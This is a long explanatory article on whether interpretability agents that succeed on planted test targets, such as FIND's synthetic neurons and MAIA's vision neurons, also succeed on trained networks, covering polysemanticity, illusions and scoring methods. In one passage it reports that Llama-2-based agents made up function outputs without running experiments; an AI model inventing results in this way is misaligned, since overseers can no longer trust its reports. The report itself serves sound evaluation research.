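# Why interpretability agents that succeed on planted tests may not succeed on real networks

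## What planted tests are and what they are meant to predict

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses and runs experiments on another neural network, then explains part of that network or its behaviour. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute and how. Developers specify the learning procedure, but training determines what the network learns and stores it as numbers without labels. For years researchers did most of the labelling by hand, but large models have far too many parts for that, which is why there is interest in using agents.

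Testers need to check an agent's explanations before anyone relies on them, and they usually do so with a planted testbed. This is a set of targets into which they have built a mechanism or behaviour themselves, so they know the correct answer (the ground truth) and can score the agent against it. The networks that people want explained have no such known answer. Transfer is the extent to which results on planted targets also hold for real networks. Without it, a high score is little evidence that the agent can explain real networks correctly.

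### The parts of a network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. These numbers are the network's activations. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that outputs one number for each token, high for some inputs and near zero for others. At each position, an attention head gives a weight to every token so far and adds a weighted mixture of their information to that position. A component is any part of the network that one can explain on its own.

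A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one from a small two-layer model. Suppose a text runs A B C A B, and the model should continue it with C. An attention head in the first layer copies information about every token one place to the right, so the position that holds C also holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to that position, which it can find only because of the copied information, and this makes the model more likely to predict C.

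Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons a less obvious choice of what to explain. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To call a neuron polysemantic, Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activation changes the behaviour tied to each of the things it responds to.

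The leading explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. On this view, a feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across neurons that tracks one concept. If features outnumber neurons, their patterns have to overlap.

A layer of two neurons is enough to show the effect. Suppose legal language adds (1, 3) to the outputs of the two neurons, DNA sequences add (3, 1), and Hebrew text adds (2, 2). The first neuron outputs 1 for legal language, 3 for DNA and 2 for Hebrew. Somebody who sees only a 3 from this neuron cannot tell a DNA sequence from a legal text in Hebrew, since 1 + 2 is also 3. The two neurons together can separate the features when only one is present, because the ratio between the outputs is different for each feature. But a gene patent, which contains both legal language and DNA, gives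 (4, 4), the same as Hebrew at double strength. This confusion is called interference, and it does the network little harm if the features seldom occur together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observed the trade-off in small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When features were nearly always present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in opposing pairs, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. When features outnumber neurons, some must share neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows by simple counting. Whether superposition makes neurons polysemantic in large language models remains open. Barez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even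 though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern in the dictionary is called an SAE feature. Training penalises reconstruction error. It also penalises the total strength of the patterns in use, which keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reports finding more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons, including features for legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text.

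### One run of an agent

The paper on *FIND*, a benchmark of synthetic functions (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), shows a complete run by an agent built on GPT-4. The agent was tested on an artificial neuron, a function that takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the word belongs to a concept the testers had chosen. The agent had to work out the concept.

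The agent first tested cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house. Car scored 0.98 and the others scored near zero. The next batch mixed emotions with two vehicles, and bicycle scored 0.41 while airplane scored 0.001. The agent hypothesized that the function responded to transport and tested more vehicles against unrelated words. Bus scored 0.98, train 0.13 and boat almost zero. The agent narrowed its hypothesis to ground transport, and one more round supported it, with motorcycle at 0.95, scooter at 0.54, and helicopter and submarine near zero. The agent then stopped and reported that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. The whole procedure, for any target, is to form a hypothesis, test it, revise it and report the result.

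The planted concept was road transport, so the report is close but slightly too broad, because a train is a ground vehicle and the agent had already seen it score 0.13. The testers can tell because they know which concept was planted. If the neuron had come from a trained network, the same 0.13 might have been the edge of the concept, a faint second meaning or noise, and the testers would have had no known answer to check.

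### The tools an agent may use

The GPT-4 agent worked with a black-box tool, which uses only a target's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change a model's internal activations. Activation patching does both. It takes an activation from one run of the network, inserts it into another run and measures the change in the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of moving activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the patched component matters for distinguishing the two prompts. The test does not show which components handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

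The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the matrix that the model normally uses at the end to turn activations into scores for words. This shows which words the model would favour if computation stopped at that layer. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text, and the experimenter watches how the behaviour changes. An agent can use a sparse autoencoder to look up the features that are most active on a given input.

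In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models, called activation oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In their opening illustration, the oracle names the secret word "tree", which the other model hints at but never states. Barez and colleagues warn that such a model may reconstruct the original input and infer its answer from that, so a correct answer does not prove that the oracle has read the relevant activation.

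### Why testers plant the answer

Nobody has the correct description of a component of a real network. Researchers only have descriptions that seem convincing, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* urges them to treat each one as a hypothesis until it has passed a test. Even careful descriptions can be incomplete, as in the research Barez and colleagues recount on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them. Anyone testing an agent on these networks in 2023 would have graded it against an account that later needed two revisions.

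Planting removes this difficulty. Testers can write a function and hide its code, as Schwettmann and colleagues did. They can compile a simple program into a network's weights, or train a network so that it has to follow a circuit they specified. They can also make a model organism, which is a language model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Testers usually make one by narrow fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on data concentrated on one topic or behaviour. A naturally occurring behaviour, by contrast, is one that arose in ordinary training without any tester intending it.

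The people who build planted tests have always meant them to bear on real networks. Schwettmann and colleagues offered theirs as a way to learn how interpretability methods perform before anyone applies them to real models. MIT's own account of the work, *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024), goes further and says the test setting "translates to real-world performance". That was a hope when Gordon wrote it, since a score on synthetic functions cannot by itself establish anything about trained neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* raises the possibility that a field which concentrates on small artificial models will end up with methods that fail to generalise. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) states that scores on model organisms generalise only if the planting has not made the behaviour unrealistically easy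 to read.

### Level, ranking and screening

"Transfer" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. A claim about level is that a score of 90% on planted targets means about 90% on real ones. A weaker claim, about ranking, is that the method that does better on planted targets also does better on real ones, whatever the scores. A still weaker claim, about screening, is only that a method that fails the planted test will also fail on real networks.

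An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that three methods are tested on both planted and real targets, with a pass mark of 50% throughout, and that a judge who somehow knew the truth could mark their explanations of the real ones.

| Method | Correct on planted targets | Correct on real targets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 55% |
| C | 30% | 15% |

Planted scores are poor predictors of the level of performance on real neurons. A team that used method A to label 1,000 real neurons would expect about 100 wrong labels and would get 600. The team could not correct the forecast by subtracting a fixed amount from every planted score, because A loses 50 points, B loses 25 and C loses 15. Planted scores also get the ranking wrong. A beats B on planted targets but loses to B on real ones, so a team that chose the winner of the planted test would choose A, which does not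 pass in use, and reject a method that does.

Planted tests are a quick way to rule out methods that don't work. Method C fails on both planted and real targets, so a team that dropped it after the planted test lost nothing. But passing a planted test doesn't show that a method will work on real targets. Method A passed the planted test and then failed on real targets, so a pass only justifies further testing.

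Screening can fail too. If a method D, built for untidy components, scored 40% on clean synthetic targets and 60% on real ones, the planted test would have rejected the best of the four methods. This could happen even if the ranking were preserved. If the real targets were easier, every method could keep its place while some of those below the pass mark rose above it. Only an accurate prediction of the level of the real scores ensures that the ranking and screening are accurate too. The number of methods also matters, because three methods can be ranked in six orders, so a planted and a real ranking of three will agree by chance one time in six. A screen that has rejected only one method is supported by a single observation.

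*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares error rates on planted circuits and on circuits in pretrained language models, though for a method of scoring circuits rather than for agents. Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking how closely the output still matches the original. The study measured how often one such score ranked the worse of two candidate circuits higher, where the worse circuit was the one that reproduced the behaviour less well on fresh examples. On InterpBench, a collection of networks with circuits built into them, this happened in 8.7% of cases when the disabled activations were replaced with activations from other inputs, 12.0% when they were replaced with averages, and 28.9% when they were replaced with zeros. For circuits in pretrained language models, the rates were 18.0%, 27.6% and 41.2%. The planted error rates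 were poor predictors of the pretrained ones, which were more than twice as high in two of the three conditions, but the order of the conditions was the same. The two collections also differ in their tasks and models, so planting may not account for the whole gap.

Four differences between planted and learned targets could make any of these predictions wrong. The most familiar is polysemanticity. Learned components may also be noisy, responding weakly and irregularly to inputs unrelated to their main role. Learned mechanisms may be distributed across many components, some of which duplicate the work of others. Finally, a planted target has a correct description because its maker wrote one, but a learned component may not have a single correct description. For example, one account may describe an attention head as "a previous-token copier" and another as a particular matrix operation, and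 both can fit every experiment anyone has run.

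## Synthetic functions compared with real neurons

The artificial road-transport neuron is one of 2,275 functions in FIND (Function Interpretation and Description), a benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues. Earlier tests with known answers were small (OpenAI's had 19 synthetic neuron puzzles), and FIND set the pattern for larger ones. One thousand of its functions work on numbers, another thousand work on strings of text, and 75 map a thing to a fact about it, such as a country to its capital. The remaining 200 imitate neurons and are the closest FIND comes to the parts of a real language model.

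### How FIND makes a neuron

Each synthetic neuron is a set of instructions to Vicuna-13B, a small open language model. The prompt names a concept, gives a word, and tells Vicuna to return only 1 if the word is related to the concept and only 0 otherwise. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the exponential of the logit is proportional to the token's probability. FIND takes the exponentials for the tokens "1" and "0", written p1 and p0, and the neuron's output is

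s = p1 / (p0 + p1).

The output depends only on the gap between the two logits. It is 0.5 if they are equal, 0.98 if the logit for "1" is higher by 4, and 0.02 if it is lower by 4. Most words therefore score close to 0 or 1. The output measures Vicuna's confidence in a yes-or-no answer, which is not quite the same as how strongly a word belongs to a concept. The 0.13 for "train" is a moderately confident "no".

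To check that the neurons work, the researchers had people list ten related words for each of the 140 concepts. The neurons' mean output was 0.85 on these words and 0.08 on distractors taken from other concepts' lists. A few neurons did much worse. The hiking neuron gave only 0.38 on its own words, and the linguistics neuron gave 0.46 on distractors. In such cases the planted label describes the function poorly, so an agent that accurately reported what it observed could lose marks.

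FIND imitates polysemanticity with 60 neurons that each combine two concepts. Vicuna is instructed to return 1 if the word relates to either concept, so a neuron for "winter sports OR plants and botany" should give a high output for both "skiing" and "fern". The agent is told in its prompt that a function may be selective for more than one concept and that it should report all of them.

Other parts of the benchmark imitate noise. About 15% of the numeric functions add a random number to the output, drawn from a normal, uniform or Poisson distribution. Another 15% have a corrupted interval, where random values close to the function's mean replace the proper output, and the agent has to report where the interval begins and ends. Among the factual functions, 50 return "undefined" for part of their domain, such as countries in Asia. None of the 200 neurons has added noise or corruption, so no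 agent is tested on noise and polysemanticity in the same target.

### What the GPT-4 agent achieved in 2023

The best agent that Schwettmann and colleagues tested, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its success varied considerably with the category of function and the scoring method. For the neurons and factual functions, the researchers also gave GPT-4 ten example inputs, two of them related to the function, either in place of experiments or as a starting point for them.

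| Functions | What counts as success | Agent alone | Examples only | Agent starting from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code with a small enough error | 33% | not run | not run |
| Strings | Code with exactly the right output | 23% | not run | not run |
| Strings | Description picks the right case of three | 82% | not run | not run |
| Neurons | Description picks the right case of three | 56% | 89% | 89% |
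| Factual | Description picks the right case of three | 78% | 74% | 92% |

The three-way test is lenient. A second language model reads the agent's description and chooses which of three cases fits it, where one case comes from the target function and two come from other functions. Guessing gives 33%. If the second model guessed whenever a description was bad, a score of 56% would mean that only about a third of the descriptions were useful, since 34% + 66%/3 = 56%. A description that names only one of an OR neuron's two concepts would also score well. If half the test words came from each concept, it would score 100% on the half it covers and 33% by chance on the other half, or 67% overall. The scoring method made a large difference for the string functions, where the agent scored 82% on descriptions and 23% on code for the same functions.

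Giving the agent ten words, two of them related to the neuron's concept, raised the score on neurons from 56% to 89%, and with those words GPT-4 did just as well without running any experiments. The agent's main difficulty was finding a word that activated the neuron. It tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which are no help in identifying a neuron for arachnids. But the related words came from lists that people had written for the planted concept, so the agent was in effect given part of the answer. For a real neuron, researchers have to search a body of text for inputs that activate it, and what they find depends on the text.

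All these scores come from long-outdated models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of FIND with current ones. Other tests in which models find a hidden rule by experiment give some idea of the progress since. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 96 hidden functions. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring over 70% on most of the easy functions, but its average fell below 40% on some of the hard tasks. The test most like FIND's neurons is *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), in which twelve models had to discover a hidden semantic property by proposing examples. None came close to optimal performance, and the models that tried to refute their own hypotheses did better than those that looked for confirmation. *ChiProgramBench* (November 2026) set a much harder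 task, in which agents rebuilt hidden computer chips from experiments on their pins. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded fully in 14 of 36 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 12, while four other models never did. A current agent would probably beat GPT-4's scores on FIND easily, but that wouldn't show whether FIND's neurons are enough like real ones.

### Many unrelated contexts

A synthetic function that joins two concepts with OR is only mildly polysemantic. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the open Pythia models for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they found many neurons whose activations separated it almost perfectly from phrases sharing only one of its words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest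 model responded to "prime factors" among many other things, but over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". An explanation based on those 20 examples would miss nearly everything the neuron does.

The same study shows why explaining such neurons one at a time may be the wrong task. Gurnee and colleagues identified three neurons that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other inputs, some more strongly, but those inputs differ between neurons, so the sum of the three outputs separates the phrase from nearly everything else. The network can therefore represent the phrase reliably even though no single neuron does. FIND has no groups of neurons that jointly represent something, because each of its neurons is separate.

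Some real neurons do resemble FIND's simpler ones. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to respond to a single thing, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. They stress that this is hard to prove, because any sample could miss a rare second trigger. Even these neurons depend on context in a way that FIND leaves out. One fires on the word "return" only in Go code, which an agent that tests isolated words, as FIND's does, could not discover.

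Newer methods try to measure how many things a neuron responds to. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster. OpenAI had earlier labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but its PRISM labels included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

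The PRISM paper tested its labels by generating text to fit each one and measuring how often that text activated the neuron more than control text did, where 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single descriptions. This comparison favors PRISM because the best of five tries has an advantage over one. With labels shuffled between neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average over all five labels was 0.65, and 0.52 after shuffling. So at least one label is usually good, but the evidence that all five name real triggers is weaker. PRISM also always produces five clusters, so it cannot be used to count a neuron's concepts.

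*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many concepts each neuron responds to. Its method drafts a broad explanation from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, splits it into separate conditions and groups those with the same meaning. The system found about 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. By that count, an OR of two concepts is about right for the two smaller models. But the count includes only concepts that appear among strong activations, and it depends on how finely the system divides meanings.

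### The interpretability illusion

Even a clear pattern among the strongest examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from several sources through BERT, an early language model from Google, and collected those that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who looked at only one of these sources could have confidently settled on an explanation unrelated to the other two.

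The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and 14% of the random sets. Across four sources, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The sample was only 25 neurons. Each "neuron" was one number in BERT's final summary of a sentence, a different kind of unit from those Gurnee and colleagues studied.

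Random directions gave patterns 82% of the time, as often as the neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. They also found that each source occupies its own region of BERT's activations, which explains why the pattern changes with the source. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron encodes a concept.

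FIND cannot produce this illusion because its neurons have the same planted concept whichever words the agent tries. A pattern that holds in one batch of words will nearly always hold in the next. An agent that stops after one convincing batch therefore loses little accuracy on FIND but could be badly wrong about BERT.

A more recent study, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the choice of text still matters. It scored explanations of SAE features in two language models, then repeated the scoring with a new random draw of examples from the same text. The average scores hardly changed, but on three of the four scoring methods, the ten best-explained features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

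### Graded and weak activations

In an OR neuron, both concepts push the output towards 1, but trained neurons use more of their range. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in several language models on text with known topics. For many of the neurons most relevant to a topic, each topic's activations formed a bell-shaped curve with its own centre and limited overlap with the others. One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B was mainly associated with science and technology news. Articles near the middle of its range for that topic were about microprocessors. Those at the upper end also covered business matters such as subscription plans, and those at the lower end touched on sport and world affairs. Topics were much less well separated in early layers and in less relevant neurons. Where they are well separated, a neuron's strongest activations are a poor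 guide to its main topic.

Weak activations also make it hard to choose which examples to base an explanation on. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that explanations of SAE features written from the most strongly activating examples were concise and specific but failed to cover the rest of the activations. When the examples were sampled evenly across activation strengths, some explanations became too broad to mean much. FIND's agents rarely face this choice because few words produce intermediate outputs.

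An invented example shows how this affects a score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines precision as the share of inputs fitting a description that activate the neuron, and recall as the share of activating inputs that fit the description. In the example, 100 of 1,000 inputs are about winter sports, 100 are about plants and 800 are about other things. An OR neuron fires on every winter sports and plant input and on nothing else. A second neuron fires on 90 of the winter sports inputs, mostly strongly, and on 360 of the other 900 inputs, mostly weakly. Those 360 include 40 of the plant inputs. An agent describes both neurons as "responds to winter sports", then tries adding plants to the description.

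| Neuron | Description | Inputs that fit | Inputs that activate | Both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Winter sports | 100 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| OR | Winter sports or plants | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long tail | Winter sports | 100 | 450 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Long tail | Winter sports or plants | 200 | 450 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Adding one more phrase completes the description of the OR neuron without lowering precision, but adding the same phrase to the description of the long-tailed neuron raises recall from 0.20 to 0.29 and cuts precision from 0.90 to 0.65. The agent could keep adding concepts indefinitely, and the description would become a list of them.

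The score also depends on what counts as active. Suppose that only 60 winter sports inputs and 20 others activate the second neuron strongly. If the tester counts only these as active, the one-line description has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75. Recall has nearly quadrupled for the same neuron and description. For an OR neuron with outputs close to 0 or 1, almost any cut-off gives the same result.

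Weak activations may sometimes be harmless interference that a good explanation should ignore, but only an experiment on the network can show whether they are, since many weak activations can add up. If the 90 winter sports activations average 4 and the 360 others average 0.5, a third of the neuron's total output comes from inputs that the description leaves out.

Huang and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 for 300 of the best-scoring explanations of real neurons in GPT-2 XL. The one-line description of the OR neuron also has a recall of 0.50, but a tester cannot tell from recall alone whether the missing half is one omitted concept or hundreds of unrelated ones.

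### Noise that does not average out

An agent can average out the random noise in FIND's numeric functions by calling a function repeatedly on the same input. The mean of 100 calls has a typical error one tenth that of a single call. Repeated calls don't help with a trained network, because it normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same input. When a real neuron's activations differ from what an explanation predicts, the difference is mostly the neuron's response to something the explanation omits, not random noise.

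Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers. It separated these titles from a random sample of other text almost perfectly, with a combined precision and recall score above 0.95. But paper titles made up less than half of its activations. Inspection showed that the rest, which could have been mistaken for noise, were section titles. The test missed this because section titles are rare in a random sample of other text.

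Sparse autoencoders similarly never reconstruct a network's activations exactly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a simple linear calculation on the original activation predicts a large part of the error, and that the errors of a small autoencoder predict which tokens a large one reconstructs badly. Purely random errors would not be predictable in these ways, although researchers had speculated that some of the error might resemble random noise.

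Averaging over different inputs helps only if the omitted property varies among them. Adding a thousand more Quora questions would have made the song-title explanation of neuron 221 look more secure, because the sample would still have had no novels or encyclopedia articles. The interference described earlier, where a gene patent looks like Hebrew text, also recurs whenever the same features occur together.

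FIND's corrupted domains imitate real neurons better than its random noise does. A function that gives the capital of every country except those in Asia has a systematic exception, as some real neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons for programming languages don't activate inside comments. The GPT-4 agent missed the planted exception in almost every case, even though its prompt told it to look for one. These misses barely affected scores on the three-way test, because only two of the ten test cases came from the corrupted part. The corrupted functions even scored slightly higher than the intact ones. An agent that misses exceptions in a clean function when told to look for them has little chance of finding them in a neuron without being told.

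### FIND as a test of building blocks

Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" capabilities, not as a substitute for real networks. The ultimate test, they say, is whether a method yields useful insights about real models. They argue that black-box description is worth testing separately because almost every automated method includes it, and that simple benchmarks with known answers have driven much of the progress in language models. They acknowledge that most interpretability research uses white-box tools, which FIND leaves out.

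Some of FIND's results support this claim about screening. Agents built on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, often invented a function's outputs without running it, and they scored around chance on the planted neurons. An agent that makes up its data will do no better on a real network, however much trained neurons differ from planted ones.

Low scores are harder to interpret when the agent has to find a first active word itself. Without example words, GPT-3.5 scored 39% on the neurons and GPT-4 scored 56%. When they started from the example words, they scored 88% and 89%, so the gap between them almost disappeared. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-3.5 would have failed without the examples and passed with them. Researchers who study real neurons usually begin with active examples from a large body of text, so an agent can fail the test without examples for lacking a skill it would not need.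 Providing examples is closer to that practice, but the test's examples come from the planted concept itself and have none of the bias that led to the mistaken first readings of neuron 221.

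## One vision agent tested on synthetic and on trained neurons

FIND contains no trained neurons, but several of its makers later tested one agent on both synthetic and trained neurons. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced this agent, MAIA, which explains neurons in vision networks.

MAIA combines GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, with a set of tools that it calls by writing short Python programs. One tool returns the 15 images in a large photo collection that most activate a neuron. Others generate an image from a text prompt or edit an existing one, so MAIA can test whether a neuron that responds to a bow tie on a dog also responds to one on a child. After several rounds, MAIA reports a description and a short label.

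### Planted vision neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons from two existing models, one that finds the objects in an image that match a phrase and one that traces their outlines. A neuron planted with "tail" returns the image with only the tails visible, and its activation is the first model's score for how well they match the word. About half of the neurons respond to a single concept. Some respond to either of two concepts, such as dogs or instruments, and the rest respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is a leash.

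The concepts come from descriptions that people had written of neurons in seven trained vision models, but the researchers kept only concepts that the object finder could detect reliably. This excludes neurons that detect edges or respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern in both flowers and bicycle tires, although trained networks contain both kinds. The object finder also discards matches below a threshold, so the synthetic neurons lack the weak activations that make many trained neurons hard to describe.

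To measure agreement with the planted labels, the researchers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judge saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better. For "tail", one choice was between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The researchers compared MAIA's descriptions with those from MILAN, an older model that describes a neuron's most activating images without running experiments, and with those from human interpretability researchers, who used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the neurons.

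Judges preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73% of choices and the human experts to MILAN in 83%. They preferred MAIA to the experts in 53%, which Rott Shaham and colleagues call a slight preference. That lead could easily be chance. A quarter of 85 neurons is about 21, and ten judges for each would make roughly 210 choices. With that many choices, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 is about 7 points either way, while the paper gives 0.1 points.

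### A check that needs no label

Trained neurons have no true label to show a judge, so Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether a description predicts which images activate the neuron. GPT-4 read each description and wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. For "intricate masks", it might ask for a Venetian mask as a match and a red bus as an unrelated image. The researchers pooled the 42 prompts from MAIA's, MILAN's and the experts' descriptions. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. DALL-E 3 generated the images, and the researchers compared the neuron's average activation on the two sets.

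The pool helps expose incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its description mentions only trains, GPT-4 may pick dog prompts as unrelated, and the dog pictures will then activate the neuron. This works only if a competing description mentioned dogs, because a concept that every method missed never enters the pool.

The researchers ran this generated-image check on 100 neurons from each of three networks. ResNet-152 classifies photographs, CLIP matches images with captions, and DINO learned from images without labels. They also scored CLIP-Dissect, a simpler method that uses CLIP to match a neuron with a concept from a fixed list. The differences below come from subtracting one published average from another.

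| Source of descriptions | ResNet-152, fitting images | ResNet-152, unrelated images | Difference | CLIP, fitting images | CLIP, unrelated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 2.79 | 1.74 | 1.05 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 | 1.14 | 2.23 | 3.36 | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| MAIA | 3.50 | 1.33 | 2.17 | 3.41 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| Human experts | 4.15 | 1.34 | 2.81 | 3.29 | 1.89 | 1.40 |

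For DINO, some of the published averages do not match the layer-by-layer figures beside them. Averages recomputed from those figures differ from the published ones by about 1.4 for MILAN, 0.7 for CLIP-Dissect, 2.1 for MAIA and 3.3 for the experts.

MAIA beats MILAN on all three networks. It is also well ahead of CLIP-Dissect on DINO, but the two methods are about level on ResNet-152 and CLIP. Images that fit MAIA's descriptions produce higher activations than those that fit CLIP-Dissect's, but on ResNet-152 and CLIP the difference between fitting and unrelated images is slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect. When the researchers rescaled each neuron by its own range, MAIA moved narrowly ahead on both networks.

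Rott Shaham and colleagues also gave people a description and four sets of real photographs, and asked which set activated the neuron strongly. Guessing would give 25%. With MAIA's descriptions, people were right 79% of the time for ResNet-152, 65% for CLIP and 67% for DINO. MILAN's descriptions gave 66%, 57% and 48%, and the experts' gave 85%, 70% and 81%. MAIA had matched the experts on planted neurons, but the experts' descriptions worked better on all three trained networks, though the margin on CLIP is small.

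Another way to test descriptions is to see whether they are useful. The team trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, and then tested it with the backgrounds switched. MAIA examined 50 neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to the breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those neurons was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original. When the team chose neurons from GPT-4V's descriptions of the most activating images, without experiments, accuracy was 69.0%. MAIA's experiments seem to have helped, at least on this task.

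### Two scores with no common scale

We can't use these numbers to work out how much worse MAIA is on trained neurons than on planted ones. The 73% is a share of wins against one opponent. Two perfect descriptions would split the votes evenly, and a poor description could win every vote against a worse one. The 3.50 is an average activation, and the scale of activations varies from neuron to neuron. MAIA's descriptions averaged 0.78 in the first block of ResNet-152 and 7.10 in the last, but the experts' averages rose similarly, from 0.46 to 7.89, so most of the increase must come from the neurons rather than the descriptions.

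The team also ran the generated-image check on the synthetic neurons, where MAIA again beat MILAN and roughly matched the experts. The results for synthetic and trained neurons still aren't on a common scale, because a synthetic neuron's activation is a matching score from an object detector, while the scale of a trained neuron's activation depends on training.

Dividing by each neuron's normal variation would help. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, score a description as

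(mean activation on generated images − mean activation on control images) / standard deviation on control images.

The scoring method was tested on the output neurons of image classifiers, which are trained but have a known meaning because each stands for one class. In ResNet18, the correct class names scored 6.46 on average and random names scored −0.11.

However, it is easy to tell a correct description from a random one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether the scores from 18 scoring methods fall when a correct description is made too narrow or too broad. Most methods failed at least one of the two tests. Correlation passed both, but the difference in mean activation, which the paper treats as closely related to MAIA's check, failed at least one.

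A set of 1,000 photographs might include 10 of dogs, 10 of cats and none of other pets, and a neuron might output 1 for each dog or cat and 0 otherwise. The description "pets" then gets a mean difference of 1 − 0 = 1. "Dogs" gets 1 − 10/990 ≈ 0.99, although it misses half of the photographs that activate the neuron. The correlation with the neuron's activations is 1 for "pets" and only 0.70 for "dogs".

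Narrow descriptions are a known weakness of MAIA. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that in one run it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any of the real photographs it had seen. MAIA then stopped experimenting and gave a description specific to that scene. The generated-image check would hardly penalise such a description unless a competing one happened to include the concepts it missed.

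### Scoring descriptions over the whole activation range

An independent test, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), scored descriptions by correlation instead. It used 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, both trained to classify photographs. Five methods described each neuron, producing 1,000 descriptions. Mechanical Turk workers saw a description with 15 images at a time and marked the images that contained the concept. The score is the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations, so a description has to account for weak and absent responses as well as strong ones.

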